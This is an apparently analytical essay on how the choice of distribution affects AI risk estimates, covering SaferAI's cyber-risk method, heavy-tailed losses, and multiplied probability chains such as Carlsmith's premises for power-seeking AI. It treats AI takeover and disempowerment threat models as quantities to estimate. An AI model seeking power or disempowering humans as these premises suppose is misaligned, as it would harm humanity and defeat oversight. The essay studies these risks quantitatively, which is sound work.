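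Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain that all the randomness in the simulation comes from experts' uncertainty about the factors, and none from luck. Suppose the experts are certain that an attack succeeds on average once in ten years and costs $1 billion. Every run of the simulation then returns an expected damage of $100 million, although most years cost nothing and an occasional year costs $1 billion. The output therefore shows how likely it is that *expected* damage exceeds some amount, not how likely it is that a given year's damage does, although the paper gives the latter as an example of what the method can estimate.

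### Fitting a PERT to three answers

A PERT distribution with minimum a, maximum b and most likely value m has a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. The software sets m to the expert's best guess and searches for the a and b that bring the distribution's percentiles closest to the expert's bounds, keeping a above zero. For a best guess of 10 and a 90% interval from 1 to 100, a is almost zero and b is about 201. The fitted distribution matches the expert's 95th percentile of 100, but its 5th percentile is 3.8 instead of 1.

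Here is the PERT next to two lognormals, in millions of dollars. The first lognormal is fitted to the interval without using the best guess. The second peaks at the best guess and matches only the upper end of the interval.

| Fit | 5th percentile | Most likely value | Median | Mean | Chance above 200 | Chance above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | 3.8 | 10 | 33 | 40 | practically zero | 0 |
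| Lognormal, interval 1 to 100 | 1 | 1.4 | 10 | 26.6 | 1.6% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Lognormal, peak at 10 | 5.1 | 10 | 22.6 | 34 | 0.8% | 1 in 73,000 |

A little over half of the difference between the means of 26.6 and 40 comes from treating the best guess as the most likely value, and the rest comes from the choice of distribution family.

The PERT fits the expert's answers even worse than the poor match at the lower end suggests. If the distribution has a single peak at the expert's best guess of 10 and no loss is negative, its curve can't slope downward between 0 and 10. Each million-dollar step from 1 to 10 must then hold at least as much probability as the step from 0 to 1, which the expert put at 5%. So an expert who means all three answers literally must think there is at least a 50% chance of a loss below 10. The PERT puts that chance at only 15%.

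The maximum also depends on the expert's confidence in the range, which has nothing to do with a physical limit. If the expert gives the same three numbers but is only 80% sure of the range, the largest loss the model allows rises from 201 to about 245, though the expert has said nothing about what losses are possible.

### Why SaferAI chose bounded distributions

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues give three reasons for using beta distributions, which include the PERT. Betas are convenient for updating a probability on new data, can be skewed in either direction, and have limits, with the advantage of "completely preventing unrealistic or impossible estimates". A footnote lists gamma and lognormal distributions for quantities as possible extensions. The team left them out to keep the first version simple, "not because they are inapplicable".

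The first reason, convenience, matters little for damage, because it applies to updating the chance of a yes-or-no event, and a Monte Carlo simulation can draw from a lognormal just as easily. Flexibility is a good reason to use a beta for a probability, but the PERT loses much of that flexibility by fixing the weight on the best guess at 4, which is why it couldn't match all three of the expert's answers.

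The third reason is stronger, because an unbounded distribution does produce some absurd draws. For ransomware against small firms, the team estimated that between 1 and 40 criminal groups use this kind of attack, with a best guess of 10, out of about 200 ransomware groups of the relevant size. A lognormal fitted to the range from 1 to 40 would exceed 200 in about 1 in 970 draws. But the PERT for the same range has a maximum of 69, so it also excludes the values between 69 and 200, which are most of the values that the team's own figures allow.

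### The ransomware baseline

The team's published ranges for ransomware without AI show how much the bound matters. The last row is the product of the factors and the team's estimated 6.4% chance of success. It excludes ransom payments, which the team estimated separately.

| Factor | 90% range | Best guess | PERT maximum | PERT mean | Lognormal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 to 40 | 10 | 69 | 18.2 | 11.9 |
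| Attempts per group per year | 75 to 500 | 200 | 750 | 262 | 229 |
| Recovery cost per attack, $ million | 0.3 to 1.5 | 0.65 | 2.2 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Recovery cost per year, $ million | | 83 | 7,400 | 253 | 131 |

The PERT distributions give an expected cost nearly twice that of the lognormals and three times the product of the best guesses. Most of the gap between the PERT and lognormal estimates comes from the number of groups, the only factor whose upper end is more than seven times its lower end. The lognormal estimate isn't necessarily better, since it doesn't use the best guesses. For the number of groups, the lognormal's median is 6.3, while the team's best guess was 10.

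In this scenario, the bound itself hardly changes the estimate. With the chance of success fixed, the PERTs limit the yearly cost to about $7.4 billion, and the lognormals give only a 1 in 7,800 chance of exceeding that. Treating the best guess as a mode has a much larger effect.

The recovery cost shows how treating an average as a mode can inflate an estimate. A survey by the security company Sophos reported an average of $638,000 for firms with 100 to 250 employees. The team rounded this to $650,000 and listed it as the most likely value. If the simulation treats it as a mode, as the method prescribes, the fitted distribution has a mean of about $830,000, which is more than a quarter above the survey's average.

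### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often summarise extreme losses with two measures, which Perrier recommends for AI risk. Value at risk at 95% is the 95th percentile of the loss distribution. Expected shortfall at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

| Fit to the loss example, $ million | Value at risk, 95% | Value at risk, 99% | Expected shortfall, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
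| PERT | 100 | 129 | 118 |
| Lognormal, interval 1 to 100 | 100 | 260 | 215 |
| Log-logistic | 100 | 364 | 474 |

All three fits have the same value at risk at 95%, because the expert stated that percentile, but their expected shortfalls differ by a factor of four. Under the PERT, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is only 18% above the expert's upper bound, close to the normal distribution's result. An assessment that reports only value at risk at the expert's own percentile would therefore not show the effect of the bound.

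The two measures can move in opposite directions. Perrier simulated a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. When AI took over all three, value at risk at 95% fell from 42.8 to 30.6, but expected shortfall rose from 50.5 to 63.1, because AI improved ordinary runs but made the worst ones worse. The simulation illustrates how the measures behave but isn't evidence about AI, since Perrier chose the distributions and gave the AI stages a small chance of extreme failure. Both measures rose in a second simulation of the same business, which modelled failures as moves between states such as "operational" and "major failure".

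### Skewed totals from bounded inputs

The human experts' total for ransomware has a mean above its 75th percentile. No single PERT distribution for a positive quantity is that skewed, because its mean is never above about its 60th percentile. A lognormal can be that skewed, but only if the upper end of its 90% interval is at least 85 times the lower end.

Part of the skew comes from multiplying uncertain factors, and part probably comes from disagreement between experts, since each run uses one randomly chosen expert's answers. If eight experts expected damage of about $100 million a year and the ninth expected $5 billion, the mean would be $644 million, far above what most of them believe. The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and this disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Experts didn't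 reliably give wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Murray and colleagues measured the correlation between range width and this distance for each expert, and it varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

Bounded inputs can therefore produce a wide and skewed total, but they can't produce a loss larger than the product of the fitted maximums. A skewed output doesn't show that the model has captured the tail of real losses.

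Whether the experts are human or simulated affects these estimates more than the choice of distribution family does. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts', and the two groups' estimates of how much AI multiplies total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also gave less weight to extreme outcomes. With the human experts' estimates, the tail of the total grew heavier as AI became more capable, but with the simulated experts' there was no clear pattern.

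### When AI seems to reduce the damage

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the expected damage was lower with October 2025 AI than without any AI. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts thought AI tools of that level could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, and their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline, which the team built from historical data.

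The second reason can lower the mean even if the expert thinks AI makes no difference. Suppose the best guess stays at 10, but the 90% interval shrinks from 1 to 100 down to 5 to 20:

| Family | Mean, interval 1 to 100 | Mean, interval 5 to 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | 40 | 11.8 | −71% |
| Lognormal | 26.6 | 10.9 | −59% |
| Normal | 50.5 | 12.5 | −75% |

The mean falls by more than half under every family, so replacing the PERT wouldn't have fixed the problem. Under the PERT, AI would have to raise the best guess and both ends of the new range about 3.4-fold to bring the mean back to its old level. The same effect lowered individual factors in several of the seven scenarios where AI did raise the expected damage, so it may have hidden some of the increase. The comparison with the baseline is fair only if both sets of ranges come from the same people, or at least from the same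 procedure.

### How heavy are the tails of real cyber losses?

The ransom figures that Murray and colleagues collected are strongly skewed. Among firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, Sophos found a mean demand of $1.7 million and a median of $330,000, a ratio of 5.2. Coveware, a ransom negotiation company, reported a mean payment of about $550,000 and an "average", presumably a median, of about $200,000, a ratio of 2.75. A PERT distribution can't match either ratio, because for a positive quantity its mean can't be more than 1.29 times its median.

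A lognormal with Coveware's ratio has a σ of 1.42, almost the same as in the loss example. With Sophos's ratio, σ is 1.81 and the 90% interval runs from about $17,000 to $6.5 million. The Sophos figures may exaggerate the skew, because the survey seems to have asked each firm about its most serious attack.

These figures describe differences between attacks, whereas the PERT in SaferAI's model describes uncertainty about the average attack. Averaging over many attacks reduces the skew but does not eliminate it. The baseline ransomware model implies about 128 successful attacks a year. If demands followed the lognormal fitted to the Sophos figures, the average demand over a year would have a standard deviation of about $760,000, or 45% of the mean, even with no uncertainty about the true mean. Attacks on large infrastructure succeed far less often, so a single one could determine the year's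 total damage.

Chen and Wang cite two studies of cyber losses with tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7. If the tail is that heavy, averaging doesn't help at all. The mean and expected shortfall are both infinite, while value at risk stays finite. The objection that wealth is finite is especially strong for ransomware against small firms, because the victim's size limits the loss.

The objection justifies some limit, but not necessarily the one the fitting routine produces. The next table keeps the PERT for losses up to $100 million and replaces its top 5% with other tails. Figures are again in millions of dollars, and a loss above the cap counts as equal to the cap.

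| Tail above 100 | Expected shortfall, 95% | Mean | Chance above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | 118 | 40 | 0 |
| Lognormal, interval 1 to 100 | 215 | 45 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Power law, index 1.5 | 300 | 49 | 1 in 630 |
| Power law, index 0.65, cap of $10 billion | 1,250 | 97 | 1.1% |
| Power law, index 0.65, cap of $1 trillion | 6,990 | 384 | 1.1% |

For the first three tails, the mean hardly depends on the choice of distribution, so the PERT is a reasonable approximation if only expected damage matters and the true tail is no heavier than these. If the tail is as heavy as the two studies found, the PERT understates the mean by a factor of two to ten, even when the heavy tail is capped. The size of the cap then matters as much as the distribution family. Nobody chose the $201 million limit, and one based on the victim's assets or the number of computers an attack could reach would be much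 easier to defend.

Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have a heavy tail, and they acknowledge in the methodology paper that their approach probably underestimates total risk in such cases. They recommend modelling the tail separately, and they note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount rather than the expected harm.

### Later work

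Researchers have since adopted the method with little or no change to its distributions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still describes it as fitting beta distributions to expert estimates and running a Monte Carlo simulation. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) focuses on evaluating simulated expert panels, which is relevant because simulated experts supplied the ranges for eight of the nine scenarios. The paper cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

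*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the approach to biological weapons, with experts estimating how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. Cyber experts can draw on decades of breach reports, but biological attacks have no comparable record. Any upper limit on the damage is therefore harder to check, and the estimated size of the worst outcomes depends almost entirely on the experts and on whoever fits a distribution to their answers.

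Another option is to ask experts about extreme harm directly. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a small group of experts estimated the chance that at least one worm, a program that spreads by itself between computers, would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. The median answer roughly tripled when the experts assumed that attackers had wide access to a certain AI capability. The median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. These estimates are very uncertain, but the experts judged the chance of a $10 billion attack themselves. A PERT distribution fitted to a range that ended well below $10 billion would have made that chance zero, whatever the experts believed.

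## What happens when the uncertain quantity is itself a probability?

The experts who judged the chance of a $10 billion computer worm were estimating a probability, not a loss. Arguments about AI catastrophe often multiply several such probabilities, one for each step that would have to happen. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, the overall chance depends only on the mean of each probability, so the distribution family matters only through its effect on those means. For six steps that each have a 90% interval of 1% to 50%, normal fits give an overall chance of about 1 in 3,600, while lognormal fits give 1 in 115,000. Correlation between the steps, or reporting a median instead of a mean, can change the result even more.

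### What a range around a probability means

A catastrophe will either happen or not, so an expert who puts its chance between 1% and 50% must be unsure of some further fact. That fact might be a frequency, such as the share of advanced AI systems that would seek power if companies deployed them, or it might be the expert's own future opinion. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, prefers to talk about what one would believe after six months' thought rather than how confident one is now in a probability. When the range comes from a survey, it may show only that people disagree.

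For a decision about a single event, only the mean of the distribution matters. Suppose a hidden coin toss has set the chance of a catastrophe at either 1% or 99%. For anyone who hasn't seen the coin, the chance is the average of the two, 50%, so a fair bet on the catastrophe has even odds.

The rest of the distribution matters if the event can happen more than once. If two attempts share a hidden chance, both succeed 49% of the time, compared with 25% if each attempt has a known chance of 50%. The rest of the distribution also matters if someone can learn about the hidden chance before deciding what to do.

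### Fits that stay between 0 and 100%

A normal fit to the interval from 1% to 50% puts 4.3% of its probability below zero, and a lognormal fit puts 1.3% above 100%. A modeller who draws six independent probabilities from the normal fit and multiplies them gets a negative overall chance in 21% of runs.

The beta distribution, which SaferAI uses for probabilities, avoids this because it stays between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and its mean is a/(a + b). The modeller has to find the a and b that match the interval numerically, and here they are about 0.94 and 4.19. The logit-normal distribution, in which the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are normally distributed, also stays between 0 and 1. To fit it, the modeller converts 1% and 50% to odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, fits a normal curve to their logarithms, and converts draws from that curve back to probabilities.

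| Fit to 1% to 50% | Share outside 0 to 100% | Median per step | Mean per step | Chance of all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.3% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 1 in 3,600 |
| Uniform, widened | 3.2% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 1 in 3,600 |
| Beta | 0 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 1 in 26,000 |
| Logit-normal | 0 | 9.1% | 15.0% | 1 in 87,000 |
| Lognormal | 1.3% | 7.1% | 14.3% | 1 in 115,000 |

The beta and the logit-normal both stay between 0 and 1, but the overall chances they give differ by a factor of 3.4. The beta suits an expert who reasons from past cases, since this particular beta resembles the belief of someone who has seen about one success in five trials. The logit-normal suits an expert who starts with odds and multiplies them up or down as evidence comes in.

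The lognormal is hard to justify for a probability this large. Counting its draws above 100% as 100% lowers the overall chance to 1 in 166,000, and discarding them lowers it to 1 in 281,000. The result also depends on whether the modeller fits the chance that a step happens or the chance that it doesn't. An expert who gives a step a 1% to 50% chance of happening also gives it a 50% to 99% chance of not happening. A lognormal fitted to the second interval has a mean of 71.9%, which leaves a 28.1% chance that the step happens. Over six steps, the overall chance is then about 1 in 2,000, which is 57 times the chance from the unadjusted fit to the first interval, although the expert's belief hasn't changed. The other four fits give the same answer for both intervals.

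The choice of distribution matters much less when the interval is centred on 50%. For six steps with intervals of 20% to 80%, every fit in the table except the lognormal has a mean of exactly 50% per step, which gives an overall probability of 1 in 64. The lognormal gives 1 in 143.

### Why the means are enough

Suppose the probability of one step, p₁, can take the values x₁, x₂ and so on, with chances r₁, r₂ and so on. The probability of another step, p₂, can take the values y₁, y₂ and so on, with chances s₁, s₂ and so on. If the two are independent, the pair (xᵢ, yⱼ) has a chance of rᵢsⱼ, so the mean of the product is

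E[p₁p₂] = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢyⱼrᵢsⱼ = (Σᵢ xᵢrᵢ) × (Σⱼ yⱼsⱼ) = E[p₁] × E[p₂].

The double sum splits into a product of two sums because each term is a factor that depends only on i times a factor that depends only on j. Treating p₁p₂ as a single quantity and multiplying it by p₃ extends the result to three steps, and repeating this extends it to any number of steps. For continuous distributions, integrals replace the sums.

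The normal and the widened uniform give the same overall chance because they have the same mean. Differences between means compound, as they do with products of costs. The normal's mean is 1.78 times the lognormal's, so the overall chance it gives is 5.6 times as high over three steps and 32 times as high over six.

Medians don't follow this rule in general. The product of the six lognormals has a median of 1 in 8 million, 70 times lower than its mean. The median is about 1 in 2.8 million for the logit-normals and 1 in 430,000 for the betas. Switching from the beta to the lognormal therefore divides the median by about 19 but the mean by only 4.5.

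The estimate also depends on whether the catastrophe requires all six steps or just one. If any one step is enough and the steps are independent, the probability of catastrophe is one minus the product of the probabilities that each step doesn't happen. The normal fits then give 83% and the lognormal fits give 60%. That difference is fairly small for such wide intervals, and far smaller than the effect of switching from "all six" to "any one".

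### When the steps move together

If the uncertainties are correlated, the mean of a product of two probabilities gains an extra term, their covariance:

E[p₁p₂] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] + Cov(p₁, p₂).

The covariance is positive if the same fact would raise both probabilities. For example, if AI systems turn out to be very hard to align with human aims, companies are more likely to deploy a misaligned one, and people are probably less likely to regain control of it. In the extreme case, all six steps have the same probability p, which depends on one unknown fact, and the overall chance is the mean of p⁶.

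| Fit to 1% to 50% | Six independent steps | Six steps with the same p |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, widened | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 340 |
| Normal | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 300 |
| Beta | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 270 |
| Logit-normal | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 190 |
| Lognormal, capped at 100% | 1 in 166,000 | 1 in 51 |

Correlation between the steps reverses the order of the families. The lognormal gives the lowest risk when the steps are independent, because it has the lowest mean, but the highest when they share the same p. This is because p⁶ is tiny unless p is large, so the result depends on the upper tail. The logit-normal gives p a 1 in 1,500 chance of exceeding 90%, compared with 1 in 17,000 for the beta. Without the cap, the lognormal's mean of p⁶ would be about 14,000, which is impossible for a probability.

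Correlation also matters more than the choice between the two bounded families. It multiplies the beta's result by about 100 and the logit-normal's by 460. Real steps will usually fall between these extremes, and an expert's six separate intervals contain no information about where.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report is the best-known example of such a chain for AI. It divides the risk that AI systems seize power from humanity by 2070 into six premises and gives each a single probability, assuming that the earlier premises are true:

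| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand strategy and outperform people at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
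| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

If each of these numbers is the mean of a distribution, and the uncertainties about the probabilities are independent, then multiplying the numbers gives the right answer, 5%, whatever the distributions look like. The events themselves don't need to be independent, because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

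Suppose, however, that the third, fourth and fifth probabilities are all 20 points too high or all 20 points too low, with equal chance. Their means are still 40%, 65% and 40%. The overall chance is then 15.1% if they are too low and 0.9% if they are too high, for an average of 8.0%. If the three errors were independent, the average would stay at 5.1%.

Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are. Using low-end values for every premise gave an overall estimate of about 1%, and using high-end values gave about 40%. Sampling from distributions narrowed that range, but Carlsmith notes that it missed some of the correlations.

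A long chain of premises may give too low a number for two other reasons. People are often reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to push the product down. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, so the product is a lower bound. Carlsmith checked for the first problem by rewriting the argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but this was a weak test because he had already settled on the longer version. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises "linear" models of this kind more generally. He argues that, for someone with no reason to favour any outcome, the relationships between the layers make doom more probable than it might first seem.

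### Why uncertainty matters for the Fermi paradox

A well-known argument for replacing single numbers with distributions comes from the search for alien life. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets where life begins. Many published estimates of N are large, yet nobody has detected any aliens, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox arises because people ignore how uncertain the factors are.

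Sandberg and colleagues' simplest example multiplies nine factors to get the chance of intelligent life arising at a star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If a modeller sets each one to 0.1, the chance is 1 in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 stars with intelligent life, and the chance that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when Sandberg and colleagues drew the factors at random from that range, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21.45% of the time.

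The uncertainty leaves the expected number of such stars at 100 and the chance for any single star at exactly 1 in a billion. It does change the chance of an empty galaxy, because all 100 billion stars share the same nine unknown factors. If the true values of those factors give an expected number N of such stars, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^(−N), which is close to 1 when N is far below 1 and practically zero when N is 100 or 100 million. Very high values of N therefore can't offset very low ones when this chance is averaged. A one-off AI catastrophe is like a single star, so the same reasoning doesn't lower its probability.

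In their full model, N has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. Multiplying the means of the seven distributions gives about 28 million, as the product rule predicts. There is a 52% chance that N is below 1 and a 38% chance that it is so low that we are probably alone in the observable universe.

Sandberg and colleagues use log-uniform distributions for six of the factors. For the seventh, the share of planets where life begins, they use a lognormal for the rate at which life arises, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They then convert the rate λ to a share with the formula 1 − e^(−λ), which keeps it between 0 and 1. With a lognormal this wide, about 98% of draws give a share below 1% or above 99%, with roughly equal chances of each. Fodor, in *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, objects that this factor largely drives the result, that Sandberg and colleagues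 don't clearly justify their unusual model of it, and that slightly different choices bring the paradox back.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on the 52%, but a weaker version of the result doesn't depend on a fitted curve. When Sandberg and colleagues drew each factor at random from published estimates, the chance that N was below 1 was still 30%. They also concluded that the rarest step is probably the origin of life, not the survival of civilisations, and replacing the log-uniforms with lognormals didn't change this. For that question, the width of each distribution matters much more than its family.

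### "Dissolving" AI risk

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates applies the same random-draw method to a version of Carlsmith's chain and estimates the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. The essay first appeared online in 2022 under the name Froolow, and Open Philanthropy later chose it as one of six winners in a contest for new considerations about AI timelines and risk.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Respondents assumed that AGI would exist and gave a probability for each of six steps. The averages ranged from 57.0% for AI disempowering humanity once it had the power to do a lot of damage, to 97.2% for strong incentives to build and use AGI. Multiplying the six averages gives 18.7%. For the 14 people who described themselves as at least marginally expert, the product is 29.6%, mainly because they put the disempowerment step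 at 75.9%.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random, separately for each of the six steps, and multiplied the six answers. About 51% of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated odds, converted back to a probability.

The essay's explanation is that low and high answers don't cancel out when multiplied. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% have a product of about 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% can't raise it. This correctly explains why so many simulations give a low risk, but it doesn't lower the mean, because the few simulations with a high risk offset the rest.

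### What drives the 1.6%?

The distribution family plays no part in the headline result, because Bates drew the survey answers directly and fitted no curve to them. The only adjustment was to change answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%. The table separates the other two choices:

| How the six steps are combined | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% | 9.74% |
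| Draw each step from a random respondent, then average | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Multiply each respondent's own six answers, then average | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The choice of summary statistic has the largest effect. For the same 5,000 simulations, the ordinary mean is six times the geometric mean of the odds. The ordinary means in the first two rows nearly agree, as expected from the product rule, with small differences due to random draws and missing answers. The geometric mean of the odds gives 18.7% when the averaging comes before the multiplication and 1.6% when it comes after. Because extreme values influence it so much, it is above the ordinary mean for single steps, where most answers are high, and below it for the products, which are mostly low.

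Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step raises the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. If a modeller had fitted distributions to the answers, the choice of distribution family could have affected the result, because it would have determined how much probability lay near zero.

Correlation matters less, but it still nearly doubles the mean. Drawing each step's answer at random ignores that a pessimist about one step is more likely to be a pessimist about the next. Suppose an optimist gives every step 10% and a pessimist gives every step 90%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 53%, which average 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean of 1.6% and a median of 0.07%, neither of which is close to what either person believes. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" but doesn't consider the objection fatal.

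To argue for looking beyond the mean, Bates points out that a shop would sell no trousers if it made them for the average number of legs, which is slightly below two. The analogy works when people can find out which case they are in before they act. Suppose a precaution would remove the whole risk but is as bad as a 5% chance of catastrophe. At a mean risk of 9.65%, the precaution is worth taking, even though more than half of the simulations put the risk below 3%. If research could first show whether the risk was low, people might be able to skip the precaution. Bates's advice to fund such research is therefore sound, but anyone who has to decide before the research is done should use the mean.

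The forecasters who recommend pooling predictions with the geometric mean of the odds have a better argument, but it supports averaging respondents' overall estimates this way, not 5,000 mixtures of different people's answers. Multiplying each respondent's own answers together and then pooling the products gives 2.3%. The survey also asked directly for the overall chance of catastrophe, and pooling those answers the same way gives 23.2%. The comparison is rough because some people skipped questions, but a tenfold gap suggests that splitting the question into six steps lowered the estimate at least as much as the choice of average did. One would also expect this effect from Carlsmith's warning about long chains.

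## How can a modeller choose a family and show that the answer does not hang on it?

A modeller can choose a family by considering what process produces the quantity, then test the choice by rerunning the whole model with families that have lighter and heavier tails. If the decision stays the same, the choice of family doesn't matter for that decision. If it changes, the modeller can question the experts further about the inputs that caused the change, or publish the spread of results. Methods that avoid choosing a single family are safer in principle, but they often give ranges too wide to use.

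### One model, three fits

Suppose experts give 90% intervals for three independent inputs: 10 to 1,000 attacks a year, a 1% to 50% chance that an attack succeeds, and a loss of $1 million to $100 million per success. The model multiplies the three inputs to get the year's expected damage.

With lognormal fits, the medians of the inputs are 100 attacks, 7.1% and $10 million, so the median damage is $71 million. The σ values are 1.40, 1.19 and 1.40, and their squares sum to 5.33. The mean damage is therefore $1.0 billion, which is exp(5.33/2) = 14.4 times the median. With normal fits, the mean damage is the product of the interval midpoints, 505 × 25.5% × $50.5 million, or $6.5 billion.

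| Fit for all three inputs | Median | Mean | 99th percentile | Chance above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $4.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $34 billion | about 4 in a million |
| Lognormal | $71 million | $1.0 billion | $15 billion | 1 in 1,200 |
| Log-logistic | $71 million | $2.6 billion | $20 billion | 1 in 500 |

The normal fits give the highest 99th percentile but almost no chance of damage above $100 billion. Compared with the lognormals, they give a higher chance of exceeding any threshold from $10 million to about $45 billion, and a lower chance of exceeding any threshold above that. They also produce negative damage in about one run in eight.

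The other two families sometimes produce a success rate above 100%. Capping those draws at 100% lowers the lognormal mean to $0.96 billion and the log-logistic mean to $2.0 billion. The chance of exceeding $100 billion falls to about 1 in 1,400 for the lognormal and 1 in 600 for the log-logistic.

In 14% of runs, at least one input is above the upper end of its interval. Those runs account for 30% of the mean under the normals, 76% under the lognormals and 92% under the log-logistics. Under the lognormals and log-logistics, most of the expected damage therefore comes from runs with an input above its interval, a range for which the experts gave only the total probability.

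### Limits and mechanisms

Before fitting a distribution, the modeller should ask whether each quantity has real limits. A success rate has them, so a beta or logit-normal distribution suits it better than any of the three families in the table. With a beta for the success rate and lognormals for the other two inputs, the mean is $1.3 billion. The loss has no obvious limit at $100 million or any other round number. Finding a defensible limit takes research, for example into the assets of the largest possible victim.

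Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) warn in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* that the worst possible case may be much worse than the worst on record. They also dismiss infinite means as a mathematical curiosity, because every real quantity is bounded. Real quantities are indeed bounded, but the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution can still depend mostly on where the bound is.

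Software can also turn a casual range into a hard limit. In MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*, a free website for fitting distributions to judgements, users first enter a range, which the tool uses in its plots. If they later pick a scaled beta distribution, the ends of that range become its minimum and maximum. The instructions say that users should be certain the quantity lies inside the range, but also that a smaller range is better.

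The modeller can next ask what mechanism produces the quantity. Besides sums and products, Ferson and colleagues describe two mechanisms that matter for risk models. If the quantity is the largest of many values, such as the worst incident in a year, its distribution tends towards one of three extreme-value families. If an event is equally likely to happen at any moment, the waiting time until it happens is exponentially distributed.

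An expert's interval can be inconsistent with the second mechanism, in which the risk is constant over time. The 95th percentile of an exponential distribution is always about 58 times its 5th percentile, because the two are ln 20 and ln(1/0.95) times the mean. An expert who gives 5 to 20 years for a first major attack, a ratio of only 4, therefore doesn't believe the risk is constant.

Thinking about mechanisms takes little effort, but it can make a modeller overconfident. Ferson and colleagues say that risk analysts widely abuse the central limit theorem, applying it to any sum or product without checking its other conditions.

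### Refitting and further questions

Refitting the model takes minutes once the code exists, so the modeller should do it before asking the experts any further questions. The modeller should change the distribution family for one input at a time, then for all of them together. If every input starts as a lognormal, switching the loss to a log-logistic raises the mean damage by 46%, and so does switching the number of attacks instead. Switching only the success rate raises it by 18%, or not at all if draws above 100% count as 100%. The experts' time is therefore better spent on the number of attacks and the loss.

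MATCH fits six families to the same judgements, which makes them easy to compare for a single input. Quantile-parameterised distributions allow a cleaner comparison when an expert has given three percentiles. Perepolkin and colleagues explain that the core of Hadlock and Bickel's Johnson family can be a logistic or Cauchy curve instead of a normal one. If the expert's percentiles are losses of $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, the Cauchy version gives a 2.5% chance of a loss above $1 billion, 50 times the lognormal's figure, and has an infinite mean. It is too extreme for a main estimate, but it shows how high the risk could be without contradicting the expert.

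For the inputs that matter, the modeller should ask for a median and one percentile far in the tail, such as the 99th. The median shows whether the expert thinks in dollars or in multiples. The 99th percentile of the loss is $121 million under the normal, $260 million under the lognormal and $364 million under the log-logistic. An answer of $300 million would rule out the normal but would barely help to separate the lognormal from the log-logistic. Tail judgements are also harder to rely on because Gosling expects, in *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, that they become less certain further into the tail.

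These questions take up a lot of expert time. Each member of SaferAI's ransomware panel gave 50 estimates, so asking for two more numbers per estimate would have added 100 answers per person. A modeller can keep the burden reasonable by asking only about the inputs that moved the result.

The modeller should then show each expert what the fit implies, in terms concrete enough for the expert to spot an error. For the lognormal loss, the modeller would say that half of all losses would be below $10 million, the most likely loss would be $1.4 million, and one in 2,000 losses would exceed $1 billion. This takes another meeting, and some experts may simply accept whatever curve they see. The modeller can make that less likely by asking for the 99th percentile before showing the curve.

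### Reporting the results

A published model should report the median, the mean and an extreme percentile for each family the modeller considers plausible. A single headline number with a note that "results were robust" isn't enough, because the median can stay the same while the mean more than doubles, as happens when the log-logistic replaces the lognormal.

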